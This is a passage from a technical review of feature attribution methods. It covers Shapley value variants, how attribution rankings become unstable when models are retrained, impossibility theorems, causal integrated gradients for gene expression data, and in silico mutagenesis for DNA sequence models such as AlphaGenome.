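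Aas and colleagues tried several ways to estimate the conditional distributions. If all the inputs follow a joint normal distribution, a formula gives every conditional distribution from the means and covariances. A Gaussian copula keeps each column's actual distribution and assumes only that the dependence between columns is that of a joint normal distribution. A third method, which gives more weight to rows that resemble the case in question, worked well for coalitions of up to about three inputs. In larger coalitions, few rows match the case on every input, and the first two methods did better.

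The causal version fills in the absent inputs with the values they would have if someone intervened to set the known ones. Heskes and colleagues show that, with a rough causal ordering of the inputs, this requires only ordinary conditional distributions. In one of their examples, obesity and sleep apnoea share a place in the ordering. Setting a patient's weight changes the apnoea if each condition worsens the other, but not if a genetic predisposition causes both. The causal version is no more computationally complex than the conditional one, but both can take much longer to compute than the marginal version.

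The earlier network that returns x₁ and ignores x₂ shows how the scores differ. The inputs have a correlation of 0.8, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. Under the conditional version, learning x₂ first raises the expected output from 0 to 1.6, and learning x₁ then lowers it to 1. Learning x₁ first raises it from 0 to 1, and learning x₂ then adds nothing. Averaging each input's contribution over the two orders gives scores of 0.2 for x₁ and 0.8 for x₂.

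| Version | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Causal, if x₂ causes x₁ | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Causal, if a common cause links them | 1 | 0 |

A further variant, asymmetric Shapley values, uses only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If x₂ causes x₁, x₂ gets the full 1.6 and x₁ gets −0.6. Heskes and colleagues point out that this restriction makes the scores sensitive to causal arrows that have no effect. In their example, a network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two independent binary inputs is 1. The inputs normally get equal scores of ¼, but adding a causal arrow of zero strength from the first to the second changes the scores to 0 and ½.

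### How large the tests were

Researchers first used very small tables to test the versions that account for dependence. Aas and colleagues simulated data with only three or ten inputs, because computing the true values requires a separate integral for nearly every coalition. In a three-input test with a linear model, Kernel SHAP did worse than all their alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05. But they had defined the true values as the conditional ones, and Kernel SHAP estimates marginal values, so it was bound to do worse. The test does show that the conditional values can be estimated accurately when there are few inputs.

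The largest real example for conditional values had 28 inputs, according to Michiels and colleagues. Heskes and colleagues demonstrated causal Shapley values on the seven inputs of the bicycle rental data, using an ensemble of decision trees as the model. In a 2023 comparison, Reddy and colleagues extended causal Shapley values to 11 inputs.

In 2026, Michiels and colleagues tested much larger artificial tables, with 100 to 1,000 inputs and a sparse linear model. They dropped conditional values from the larger tables because the runs took too long and the results were consistently poor. Causal Shapley values remained feasible with fewer samples, and for inputs at the top of the causal order they ranked the true effects nearly as well as the researchers' own gradient-based method, causal integrated gradients. However, the researchers gave the method the equations that had generated the data.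 A hospital or bank would have to estimate those relationships from its records, and the test did not measure how well that works with hundreds of columns.

### Retraining can reverse the ranking

Even an exact Shapley value describes only one trained network. Training usually involves random choices, such as the starting weights, so a second network trained on the same table may rely more on the other measurement in a correlated pair.

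Caraker and colleagues turn this into a theorem that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. People usually build such rankings from the average absolute Shapley value over many rows. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts the input with the higher score in that model first, stable if it stays the same when the model is retrained, and complete if it orders every pair of inputs. The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two inputs in a correlated group, the first scores higher in one model and the second scores higher in another.

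To prove this, suppose model A scores income above debt ratio, and model B scores debt ratio above income. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. A stable ranking must also put income first for model B. But a ranking faithful to model B must put debt ratio first, which is a contradiction. The same argument works if the ranking starts with debt ratio.

The proof is correct, and Caraker and colleagues checked it with the proof assistant Lean, but the result follows mostly from the definition of stability, because no single ranking can match two models whose rankings differ. The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on how often retraining reverses a ranking.

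Reversals can be expected when correlation is high. For example, if two standardised inputs have a correlation of 0.98, the models 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ and 0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ rank them in opposite orders, but their predictions typically differ by only 0.04, or 4% of the spread of the predictions. The models are therefore hard to tell apart with a modest amount of data. If two inputs have exactly the same role in the data, swapping their connections in a trained network gives an equally accurate network with the two scores exchanged.

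To measure how common reversals are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. They used XGBoost, a program that builds an ensemble of decision trees. In 71 datasets, at least one pair of inputs had a correlation above 0.5. In 52 of the 77 datasets (68%), at least one such pair appeared in the less common order in more than a tenth of the models.

The 68% includes every dataset with at least one unstable pair, even if both inputs in that pair hardly matter. Most rankings in an affected dataset could still be stable. Larger tables also have more pairs, which helps explain why the share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for those with 20 or more.

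Two inputs need to be similar in importance, as well as correlated, for their order to reverse between models. Perimeter and area in the breast cancer table meet both conditions, and their order differed in 48% of comparisons between tree models, close to the 50% expected by chance. In a table of 32,581 LendingClub loans, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pair in this table.

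Reversals could change the reasons lenders give refused borrowers. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 applications with five correlated kinds of income, including salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason would have depended on which model the lender used.

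The neural-network evidence comes mainly from one table. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 small networks on the breast cancer data and found that 380 of the 435 feature pairs (87%) changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons, compared with 37% for tree models. Sampling error in Kernel SHAP explains only a small part of the difference, since it affected at most 11% of pairs. Some of the instability may come from the data split, because each model normally had its own training and test rows. When the researchers kept the rows the same for the tree models, unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102. The table has only 569 samples, so the result may not hold for a bank with millions of records.

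They also ran their checks on tables of up to 500 inputs. In the largest, they compared only the 2,250 correlated pairs out of 124,750 possible pairs, and found that 1,879 were unstable. The whole analysis took 148 seconds with 20 models, but the speed depends on the type of model. Their standard procedure uses XGBoost, which trains quickly and has a specialised algorithm for Shapley values that does not need to sample coalitions. Neural networks would need 20 full training runs and 20 rounds of Kernel SHAP.

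Conditional scores can resolve a correlated pair if the two effects differ enough, but two simulations by Caraker and colleagues give conflicting results on how large the difference must be. At a correlation of 0.9 and an effect difference of 0.2, one gives a reversal rate of 48% and the other gives zero. They also acknowledge that the software setting they used does not compute conditional values exactly.

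### Bounds that apply only to trees

The impossibility theorem applies to any type of model with the Rashomon property, but several of the paper's numerical results apply only to trees. XGBoost adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors left by the previous ones. If the first tree uses one of two correlated inputs, less remains for the other to explain. Caraker and colleagues derive from this that the input used first gets 1/(1 − r²) times the other's score, where r is the correlation between them. At r = 0.9, the ratio is 5.3.

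The measured ratios were much smaller, from 1.3 to 2.5 depending on the depth of the trees. A corrected formula, which accounts for the limited information in a single split, gives about 2.1 for trees with one split, close to the measured 2.0. The exact reversal rates and the quick single-model test for instability also rely on counting splits in trees.

Lasso, a sparse linear method, can give an infinite ratio because it may drop one input of a pair entirely. In a random forest, which trains its trees independently, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. There is no formula for the ratio in neural networks. The theorem applies whenever retraining can favour either input, but it does not predict how strongly.

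### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH, which trains several models with different random seeds and averages their absolute Shapley values. An analyst then reports a tie between two inputs if the average difference in their values is less than 1.96 standard errors. This gives up completeness in exchange for stability.

Averaging 25 models reduced reversals to below 1% on artificial data. In the Taiwanese table, the average reversal rate across correlated pairs was 4%, but the bills for the fifth and sixth months still changed order 16% of the time. For perimeter and area in the breast cancer table, averaging 25 models reduced the reversal rate from 45% to 30%.

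The paper gives a rate of zero for averages of 50, but the experiment had only 50 models, so there was only one such average and no other to compare it with. The researchers' formula requires at least 2.71σ²/Δ² models to keep the reversal rate at 5%, where Δ is the average difference between the two scores and σ is how much that difference varies between models. For perimeter and area, Δ/σ is about 0.15, which suggests that 120 models are needed. The researchers also prove that any method for certifying that a ranking is stable needs a number of training runs that grows in proportion to σ²/Δ², so a better test could not avoid most of these runs.

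If five inputs are interchangeable, their order in one model depends more on the random seed than on the patients or borrowers, so it is often right to report a tie. But an average over 25 models describes what such models tend to learn, and a bank usually makes its decisions with one of them. Caraker and colleagues recommend the averaged ranking for notices of refusal, which would then give income and debt ratio as the joint main reasons. This explanation would be stable, but it could be wrong if the model that refused the loan relied almost entirely on debt ratio. For debugging a model in use, they recommend its own scores with a warning about instability, and the same seems right for explaining its decisions.

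### How many patients an experiment needs

Correlation also makes it harder to find out which of two measurements affects an outcome. Suppose researchers want to know whether weight or blood pressure matters more for a patient's health. A diet that lowers weight may also lower blood pressure. Caraker and colleagues call this a soft intervention, because the two measurements still change together. A hard intervention would change only one of them.

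Let r be the correlation that remains under the intervention. Suppose one measurement has an effect of β + δ and the other β − δ, and the researchers need to find out which is which. If they raise the first by one unit, the second rises by r units on average. The outcome then changes by (β + δ) + r(β − δ) if the first has the larger effect, and by (β − δ) + r(β + δ) if it has the smaller one. These differ by 2δ(1 − r), which approaches 0 as r approaches 1.

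The number of patients needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so it grows as 1/(1 − r)². The full bound is

n ≥ (z₁ + z₂)²σ² / [4δ²(1 − r)²]

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the outcome, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the error rates the researchers accept. With σ = 1, δ = 0.1, a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the trial needs this many patients:

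| Remaining correlation | Increase in sample | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (hard intervention) | 1 | 155 |
| 0.9 | 100 times | 15,500 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 times | 1.5 million |

The bound does not limit a hard intervention, which makes r zero however strongly the measurements are correlated in ordinary patients. A drug that lowers blood pressure without affecting weight would come close to a hard intervention. Drugs can do this for some measurements, but nobody can change the perimeter of a cell nucleus without changing its area.

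Every intervention inside a network is a hard intervention, and the output usually has no noise, so the bound limits checks against the world but not measurements of faithfulness to the network. Retraining still causes instability, because the new network may respond differently to the same intervention.

### What a Shapley value reveals about one network

A second set of impossibility theorems does not depend on correlation or retraining. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that, for complete and linear methods, someone who sees only an attribution generally cannot predict how the network responds to small changes in an input any better than by random guessing.

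"Complete" has a different meaning here: the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. "Linear" means that whenever a network adds a separate contribution from each input, an input's score depends only on its own contribution. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions, so *The Attribution Impossibility* is incorrect when it describes the theorem as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist.

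The additive case shows why the scores can mislead. Completeness and linearity together make an input's score equal its contribution at the applicant's value minus its average contribution. If a debt ratio of 30% contributes 12 points to her predicted risk and the average contribution is 8 points, the score is +4. The score is the same whether a slightly lower ratio would reduce her predicted risk or increase it. Likewise, an input whose contribution equals its average scores zero, even if a small change in that input would have a large effect.

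The general proof relies on the flexibility of neural networks. A network's behaviour near the applicant can stay the same while changes far away move the score to almost any value. The theorem assumes inputs with a continuous range and a comparison group that includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest. It does not apply to linear models, where the score depends directly on the slope, or to the gradient, which correctly describes the effect of very small changes in the input.

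People do use Shapley values in a way that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues of whether dropping an eligibility criterion from a clinical trial would change the effect on survival that the trial measured. Liu and colleagues concluded that criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect. That does not follow in general, although it may have been true of some of those criteria.

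Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the methods fail on average for a family of polynomial models. This addresses the objection that the theorem considers the worst case over a very wide range of networks, many of which no one would ever train. In experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images, the methods were again unreliable for inferring the models' behaviour.

Defenders of Shapley values argue more convincingly that the scores were designed for another purpose. Aas and colleagues explain that if a model predicts a driver's chance of crashing a car, the Shapley values divide the difference between that chance and the average for all licensed drivers among the model's inputs. The values do not describe what would happen if the driver changed slightly. Heskes and colleagues connect this to psychological research in which people explain an event by comparing it with a more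 normal alternative. Aas and colleagues also cite experiments by Lundberg and Lee in which Shapley values agreed with people's own explanations much better than did LIME, a method that fits a simple model around one prediction. Janzing and colleagues' defence of the marginal version also concerns only what the network computes, not the world.

Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that when methods disagree, asking which explanation is correct usually amounts to asking which mathematical properties someone prefers, so a study should state its assumptions along with its scores. Caraker and colleagues say their theorem is not a criticism of SHAP, because SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values.

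This defence works for someone who wants to know how a prediction came to differ from the average, but not for a refused applicant who wants to know whether paying off a loan would have changed the decision. For questions like hers, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly with different inputs, which is the basic method of causal attribution. Trying 20 values for each of 23 inputs takes 460 forward passes, or less than half a second. The bank should still make sure that each altered row is possible. For example, if it lowers her monthly payments, it should recalculate her debt ratio before running the network.

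## Gene expression with thousands of genes

A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, and biologists call the amount of RNA the gene's expression. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures the expression of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells, producing a table with one row per cell and one column per gene. Many columns are correlated because some genes code for transcription factors, proteins that raise or lower the expression of other genes. A few of these proteins each affect several hundred genes.

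A network that classifies cells may rely on a regulator's target genes and make little use of the regulator itself. Attributions true to the model then credit the targets, but a biologist who wants to know what started a change is looking for the regulator. Michiels and colleagues designed causal integrated gradients for this purpose. It extends a fast attribution method by passing credit from targets back to their regulators along a causal graph that the analyst supplies.

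### Integrated gradients

Ordinary integrated gradients, the rival method in the 2019 experiments, compares a cell x with a baseline b, here a cell in which every gene has an expression of zero. The analyst moves all the genes from b to x together in a straight line. At each point she records the network's slope for each gene, which is how fast the output would change if only that gene changed. A gene's score is its average slope multiplied by its total change:

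IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ) dα

Here α is the fraction of the path covered so far, and the slope is measured at b + α(x − b). Averaging matters when an output levels off. If f(x) = min(x, 1) and x = 2, the slope at x is zero, which would suggest that the gene does nothing. Along the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). With many genes, the scores always add up to f(x) − f(b).

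In practice, the analyst averages the slopes at about 100 points along the path. Each point takes one forward and one backward pass, which gives the slopes for all the genes at once. A cell with 6,941 genes therefore needs about 100 of each, while changing each gene separately to one new value would take 6,941 forward passes. The baseline is the weak point because no living cell has zero expression of every gene, so part of the path is off-distribution.

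### Passing credit to the regulator

The causal version splits each gene's movement along the path into a part that its regulators explain and a remainder. A gene's parents are the genes with arrows pointing to it in the graph. The method writes the expression of gene j as

xⱼ = sⱼ(parents of j) + hⱼ

where sⱼ is a prediction from the parents and hⱼ is whatever they leave unexplained. The score of gene i is then

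Rᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(dhᵢ/dα) dα + Σⱼ ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xⱼ)(∂sⱼ/∂xᵢ)(dxᵢ/dα) dα

The first integral is the direct term, which multiplies the network's slope for gene i by the part of i's movement that its parents do not explain. The sum is the indirect term. For each gene j that i controls, it multiplies the network's slope for j by how strongly i moves j and by the whole movement of i.

Suppose a regulator gene r controls a target gene t, and the network returns the target's value, so f(r, t) = t. The prediction of t from r is 0.8r. Both genes are at 0 in the baseline and at 2 in the cell. Along the path from baseline to cell, t rises by 2, and the change in r accounts for 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 of that rise. The attribution is therefore 1.6 for r and 0.4 for t.

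| Gene | Integrated gradients | Causal integrated gradients | Effect of changing the gene from 0 to 2 in the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator r | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Target t | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |

If the arrow is correct, the regulator's causal score equals the effect of actually changing the regulator, but the target's score understates the effect of changing the target. Forcing t from 0 to 2 would change the output by 2, while its score of 0.4 covers only the part of t's value that r leaves unexplained. Someone looking for a gene to block with a drug could therefore overlook t. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that the method concentrates credit at the top of the graph and may undervalue genes in the middle.

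The formula above passes credit back by only one step. In a chain a → b → c, where each gene fully determines the next and the network uses only c, gene b gets all the credit and a gets none. A second-order version adds a term for two-step routes, which gives all the credit to a. The published program doesn't cover longer routes, so a regulator gets no credit for a gene it affects only through three or more steps.

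The analyst runs the network at the same points as in ordinary integrated gradients, and the scores add up to the same total. The analyst never runs the network on the result of changing the regulator and letting its targets respond. The causal content comes entirely from the graph and the predictions fitted to it.

### The surrogate and the computation

Nobody knows the true equations linking thousands of genes, so Michiels and colleagues fit a surrogate, a separate model that predicts each gene from its parents. It learns one flexible curve for each arrow and adds up the curves for each gene's parents. This keeps the fitting manageable, but the surrogate cannot represent a gene that switches on only when two regulators are present together.

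The indirect term requires the derivative of every gene with respect to each of its parents. For 6,941 genes, a table of all possible derivatives has 48 million entries, and computing them for an arbitrary surrogate takes one backward pass per gene at every point on the path. Each pass also takes longer with more genes, so the computation grows with the square of their number. But the graph for the interferon data has only 11,737 arrows, and the derivatives for all other pairs of genes are zero. With one curve per arrow, a simple formula gives each remaining derivative. In the graphs Michiels and colleagues used, the number of arrows per gene stayed at about three, so the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of genes.

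For 5,090 cells with 6,941 genes each, fitting the surrogate took 1.8 hours on a server with two graphics processors. Computing the attributions on the same server took 2 hours, or 1.4 seconds per cell. On a smaller simulated data set, a variant that averages over 100 baselines took almost 19 hours, compared with 29 minutes for the single-baseline version.

The researchers left causal and conditional Shapley values out of both tests on cells because they judged them computationally infeasible. A rough estimate supports this. One cell would take about 3.5 million forward passes with ten random orders of the genes and 50 background samples, the settings they used on small artificial tables. At a thousand passes a second, 5,090 cells would take about 200 days.

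The networks were tiny. The one for the interferon data had a single hidden layer of 25 neurons. These times therefore show that the method can handle thousands of inputs, but not how it would perform on a large network.

### Three tests with weaker and weaker answers

Michiels and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, simulated cells and real cells. Each test has more inputs than the one before, and its ground truth is less certain.

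| Test | Inputs | Supplied graph | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 100 to 1,000 | Exact | The exact effect of each input in each example |
| Simulated cells | 2,320 to 2,494 | Exact | A list of the genes that drive the whole simulation |
| Cells treated with interferon-beta | 6,941 | From a database | Regulators inferred from the same data set |

On the artificial tables, the researchers also tested causal Shapley values, using a sparse linear model. Because they knew the equations, they could compute exactly how the model's output changes when one input is set to its actual value instead of the baseline and everything downstream responds. Causal integrated gradients ranked these effects better than the other methods tested across all inputs, and almost perfectly for inputs without parents. The near-perfect ranking mainly confirms that the calculation works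 at this size, because with a linear model the indirect term for an input without parents is close to the definition of the effect.

Most of these runs used the true equations, but a surrogate fitted to the data did nearly as well. The comparison with causal Shapley values is less fair at 464 or more inputs, because the researchers reduced the sampling for those values from ten orders to four and from 50 background samples to ten.

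In the second test, the program Dyngen simulated 10,000 cells changing from one state to another. The simulation included 48 transcription factors, 2,000 target genes and 500 housekeeping genes, which play no part in the change. A network learned to predict how far through the change each cell was. The simulator's settings show which transcription factors drive the process, but not how much each one matters in a particular cell. Causal integrated gradients scored about 98 for finding these drivers, on a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. It beat seven methods that did not use the graph, the best of which was a version of SHAP that groups correlated genes.

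The method had the exact graph that generated the data, so it could have succeeded just by ranking genes near the top of the graph highest. To examine this, Michiels and colleagues looked at six transitions, each with its own regulators. The graph is the same for every cell, so a method that relied only on it would rank the same genes first each time. Causal integrated gradients ranked the right regulators significantly above other genes in all six transitions. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, did so in two, and ordinary integrated gradients in none. This is good evidence that the scores depend on the cell. However, the researchers did not compare the overall result with a ranking based on the graph alone, such as a ranking of genes by their number of targets.

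The real data come from blood cells of eight lupus patients. Researchers treated part of each sample with interferon-beta, a signalling protein that cells release in response to viruses, and left the rest untreated. The network predicts whether a cell was treated. To build the graph, Michiels and colleagues took known interactions from the OmniPath database, dropped the least certain ones and then removed 399 arrows to break feedback loops, which the method cannot handle. The final graph connects 3,792 of the 6,941 genes. The other 45% have no arrows, so the method has no causal information about them.

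### Better on regulators, worse on changed genes

No one has a list of the true causes for these cells, so the researchers used regulators selected with SCENIC as a substitute. This program infers which genes each transcription factor controls and estimates the factor's activity from the expression of those genes. For each cell type, the researchers selected up to 50 regulators whose estimated activity differed most between treated and untreated cells. Causal integrated gradients ranked these regulators higher than DeepSHAP or ordinary integrated gradients did, with an enrichment score two to three times as large. The comparison left out the best competing method from the simulated test.

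The order reversed for finding differentially expressed genes, meaning genes whose expression differs between treated and untreated cells. Of the ten highest-ranked genes, 94% to 100% were differentially expressed for the other two methods, depending on the cell type, compared with 34% to 52% for causal integrated gradients. Among the top hundred, the ranges were 75% to 96% for the other two methods and 57% to 75% for causal integrated gradients.

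Michiels and colleagues attribute the method's low score on differential expression to its preference for upstream regulators, whose own expression rarely changes much. This is plausible because interferon activates the transcription factors STAT1 and STAT2 by modifying proteins already in the cell, which RNA measurements do not detect. In some cell types, only the causal method ranked these two genes in its top hundred. But a method that ranked irrelevant regulators too high would also score low on differential expression, so the low score cannot confirm the explanation.

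The better score on regulators is also inconclusive, because the test compared the selected regulators with all other genes, most of which are not regulators. A method that ranked all transcription factors higher, even those that don't respond to interferon, would also score well. The causal method's list included MYC, JUN and CTCF, which regulate many genes under many conditions. Comparing the selected regulators with the remaining transcription factors would be a stricter test.

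The two quantities compared are also similar by construction. SCENIC estimates a regulator's activity from its targets, and causal integrated gradients gives a regulator credit for the targets the network uses. Both can be high when the targets respond to interferon, even if a different regulator caused the response. The result does show that the method produces a different list from the usual ones, with many known regulators of the interferon response near the top. That makes it useful for choosing what to test in a laboratory, as Michiels and colleagues recommend.

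### Wrong arrows and missing causes

Any graph of gene regulation contains mistakes. To find out how much they matter, the researchers introduced errors into the graph of the simulated cells and retested how well the method found the driving regulators. The table gives the scores when the errors were in the part of the graph that contains these regulators. The score with the correct graph was 97.8.

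| Damage | 25% of arrows | 50% of arrows | 75% of arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious arrows added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| True arrows removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| True arrows reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |

Spurious arrows do little harm because the two genes have no relationship for the surrogate to fit, so it learns a weight near zero. Removing an arrow lets the target keep credit that should go to its regulator. Reversing an arrow is worse. The regulator and its target are correlated, so the surrogate can predict either from the other. It fits a strong relationship in the wrong direction, and the regulator's credit goes to the target. Errors in the arrows among housekeeping genes hardly changed the results.

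An analyst is therefore better off including a doubtful arrow than leaving it out, if she is sure of its direction. Databases do not always establish the direction. *Causal Network Discovery from Interventional Count Data with Latent Linear DAGs* (2026) points out that networks built from ChIP-seq, a technique that finds where proteins attach to DNA, record physical binding, not an effect on expression.

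The advice also fails when an unmeasured cause affects both genes. Suppose this cause raises both r and t, and the database wrongly contains the arrow r → t. The surrogate still learns that t is about 0.8r, and the regulator still gets 1.6, although changing r would not change t. More cells would not correct this, for the same reason that a billion rows could not distinguish the two versions of the world at the start.

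Michiels and colleagues tested a milder problem in artificial data by leaving out one of a gene's two parents. The median error in the indirect effects through that gene was 74% to 79% of their size, compared with 29% when both parents were in the graph. They did not consider hidden links between the parents when choosing them, so the test measures lost information more than false credit.

In the interferon experiment, the interferon itself is a hidden cause because it is not in the graph. It changes the expression of nearly 2,000 genes in one type of monocyte. A surrogate fitted to treated and untreated cells together will show a strong relationship between almost any two of these genes connected by an arrow. Fitting a separate surrogate to each group would remove most of this effect.

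### Switching genes off one at a time

Biologists can carry out the interventions that the graph is meant to replace. Perturb-seq, introduced in 2016, switches off or weakens a different gene in each group of cells, then measures the expression of all the others. A barcode in each cell identifies the targeted gene, according to the review *High‐Content CRISPR Screening*. Replogle and colleagues (2022) used Perturb-seq to target every expressed gene across more than 2.5 million human cells.

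*Systematic reconstruction of molecular pathway signatures using scalable single-cell perturbation screens* (2024) describes a suitable experiment for interferon-beta as well, and provides Perturb-seq data for the pathway with separate results for each regulator. The study covered more than 1,500 perturbations in six cell lines across several signalling pathways. Michiels and colleagues did not use these data. Cell lines differ from patients' blood cells, but the comparison would be straightforward. Switching off a regulator with a high score should weaken the response to interferon more than switching off one with a low score.

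*Central Dogma Transformer II* (Ota, 2026) reports what appears to be a successful check of this kind. Ota trained a network on DNA and the expression of 2,361 genes to predict what happens when experimenters weaken a gene, and kept five target genes out of the training data. For each of the five, he measured how sensitive the predictions were to every gene in the input and compared these sensitivities with the experimental results. The average correlation was 0.82.

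The study compares a gene's influence as an input with how much that gene's expression changed when experimenters weakened a different gene. It does not test whether influential genes have large effects when switched off. Three of the five weakened genes were not among the expression inputs, so they had no attribution scores. Ota regards the two quantities as distinct and interprets their agreement as a sign that strongly affected genes also tend to be regulators. A simpler possible explanation is that genes with high or variable expression score high on both. When he set a gene's expression to zero in the input, which is closer to a real intervention, the correlation was only about 0.07. He attributes this to the altered input being far off-distribution.

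*Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026) shows how well simple properties of genes can predict experimental results. Kendiukhov studied scGPT and Geneformer, large networks trained on millions of cells. Their attention weights control how much information the network takes from one gene when it processes another, and researchers often use these weights to infer which genes regulate which. Kendiukhov tested whether the weights predict which genes change when experimenters weaken a given gene. He measured the chance that a changed gene is ranked above an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

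Geneformer's attention weights scored 0.70 at predicting the results of experiments that weakened a gene, the same as ordinary correlation between genes. A gene's variance alone scored 0.88, although it contains no information about which gene the experimenters had weakened. Adding attention weights to simple properties like variance did not improve the predictions across 559,720 pairs of genes. The task favours genes whose changes are easy to detect, and attention did recover some known regulatory links in a separate test. But an attribution method should score higher than variance alone before anyone claims it can predict the results of these experiments.

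*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports a similar result for features extracted from Geneformer's internal activity. Weakening a gene changed at least one feature for 92 of 100 genes, but the changed features matched the known targets of only three of 48 transcription factors.

Other researchers have gone back to simulated data because they had no known causes to compare attributions with. Bontonou, Haget and colleagues (2023) did this in *Studying Limits of Explainability by Integrated Gradients for Gene Expression Models*. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) simulated 128 genes and switched each one up or down. Their attributions for individual genes recovered direct links slightly better than chance, but did not recover whether a link raised or lowered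 expression, or the total effect of each gene.

To define chance performance, they rewired the true network at random while keeping each gene's number of connections, so a method could not beat chance merely by favouring genes with many targets. In a second test, in which they revealed only a few of the true links, the attributions beat randomly chosen targets but not the rewired networks. Causal integrated gradients has not been tested against this control on the interferon data, where the control would help to separate regulators of the interferon response from regulators with many targets in general.

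Perturb-seq measures the total effect of a gene, including its downstream effects, but does not show which genes control each other directly. For a gene at the top of the graph, causal integrated gradients tries to estimate this same total effect, so Perturb-seq can be used to check the estimate without knowing the direct links.

Attribution has led to at least one confirmed target. *Toward trustworthy virtual cells*, a review of models that predict how cells respond to changes, describes ProteinTalks, a project in which SHAP scores pointed to the gene AKR1C3 as a cause of drug resistance. Researchers then weakened the gene in the laboratory, and the result supported its role. However, the network used protein measurements, and one success does not show how many other high-scoring genes would fail the same test.

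The experiments also have limits. Ota cites a comparison of two data sets in which only 56% of the genes that one regulator affected in the first were also affected in the second, so even a perfect attribution would not match every measurement. Switching off single genes also misses regulators that can replace each other, as *Regulators of interferon-responsive microglia uncovered by Genome-wide CRISPRi screening* notes of its own results. A high attribution for such a regulator could still be right, but checking this would require switching off genes in pairs, and the 155 regulators SCENIC found in the interferon data form 11,935 pairs.

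## DNA sequences with every letter changed in turn

The DNA around a gene partly determines how strongly a cell uses that gene. DNA is a chain of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T, and the human genome has about three billion of them. About 2% of these letters code for proteins, and some of the rest control gene activity. A promoter lies next to the point where a cell starts copying a gene into RNA. An enhancer can increase this copying from hundreds of thousands of letters away.

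Several neural networks predict expression from the DNA sequence alone. To find out which letters such a network relies on, an analyst can use in silico mutagenesis, which means making mutations on a computer. She replaces one letter with each of the other three in turn, runs the network and records the change:

effect of changing letter i to b = f(x with xᵢ = b) − f(x)

Suppose a network predicts an expression of 10 for a sequence that contains CGGAAT. Changing these six letters one at a time might alter the prediction as follows:

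| Original letter | To A | To C | To G | To T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | −0.1 | – | 0 | −0.1 |
| G | −3.8 | −4.0 | – | −3.9 |
| G | −4.1 | −4.2 | – | −4.0 |
| A | – | −3.6 | −3.5 | −3.7 |
| A | – | −3.0 | −3.2 | −2.1 |
| T | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | – |

Changing any of the middle four letters, GGAA, lowers the prediction by a fifth to two fifths. The ETS family of transcription factors recognises GGAA, so the network has probably learned that ETS proteins raise expression here. Computing the table takes 18 forward passes, plus one for the original sequence.

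Each entry is the individual causal effect of an intervention do(xᵢ = b). The analyst doesn't need a causal graph, because DNA letters do not determine one another's values. When a cell miscopies a G as a T, the neighbouring letters stay the same, whereas a change in a regulator gene's expression also changes the expression of its targets. The analyst also doesn't need to choose values for absent inputs, as she would for a Shapley value, because the rest of the sequence keeps its actual letters.

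The altered input is realistic too. A DNA sequence with one letter changed is still an ordinary DNA sequence, and cells produce such sequences whenever they miscopy a letter, whereas a photograph with one pixel masked is unlike anything a camera records. The network's training data may still include few of these altered sequences, because most of these networks train on a single reference genome, a standard sequence that represents the species and contains many genes but only one version of each.

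In *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by training their final network on randomly mutated sequences. Nobody had measured what those mutations do in a cell, so the network learned to reproduce the predictions of earlier versions of itself. When the mutations were left out, its score for predicting whether a variant raises or lowers expression fell by 0.06, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1.

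An in silico mutagenesis score is faithful to the network by construction, at least for the one change tested in one sequence. If a laboratory experiment later gives a different result, the score still describes the network correctly, and either the network is wrong about the biology or the experiment measured something else.

### Nine billion changes

AlphaGenome, the network that Avsec and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, takes about a million letters of DNA as input and predicts 5,930 sets of measurements along the sequence for human cells and tissues. These include gene expression, how accessible the DNA is to proteins, and splicing, in which a cell cuts sections out of an RNA copy and joins the rest. Scoring one variant takes less than a second on an Nvidia H100 processor, so the times below, which assume one second per pass, are upper limits.

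| What the analyst changes | Forward passes | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| Each letter in a stretch of 20 | 60 | 1 minute |
| Each letter in a window of one million | 3 million | 35 days |
| Each letter in the human genome | 9 billion | 285 years |
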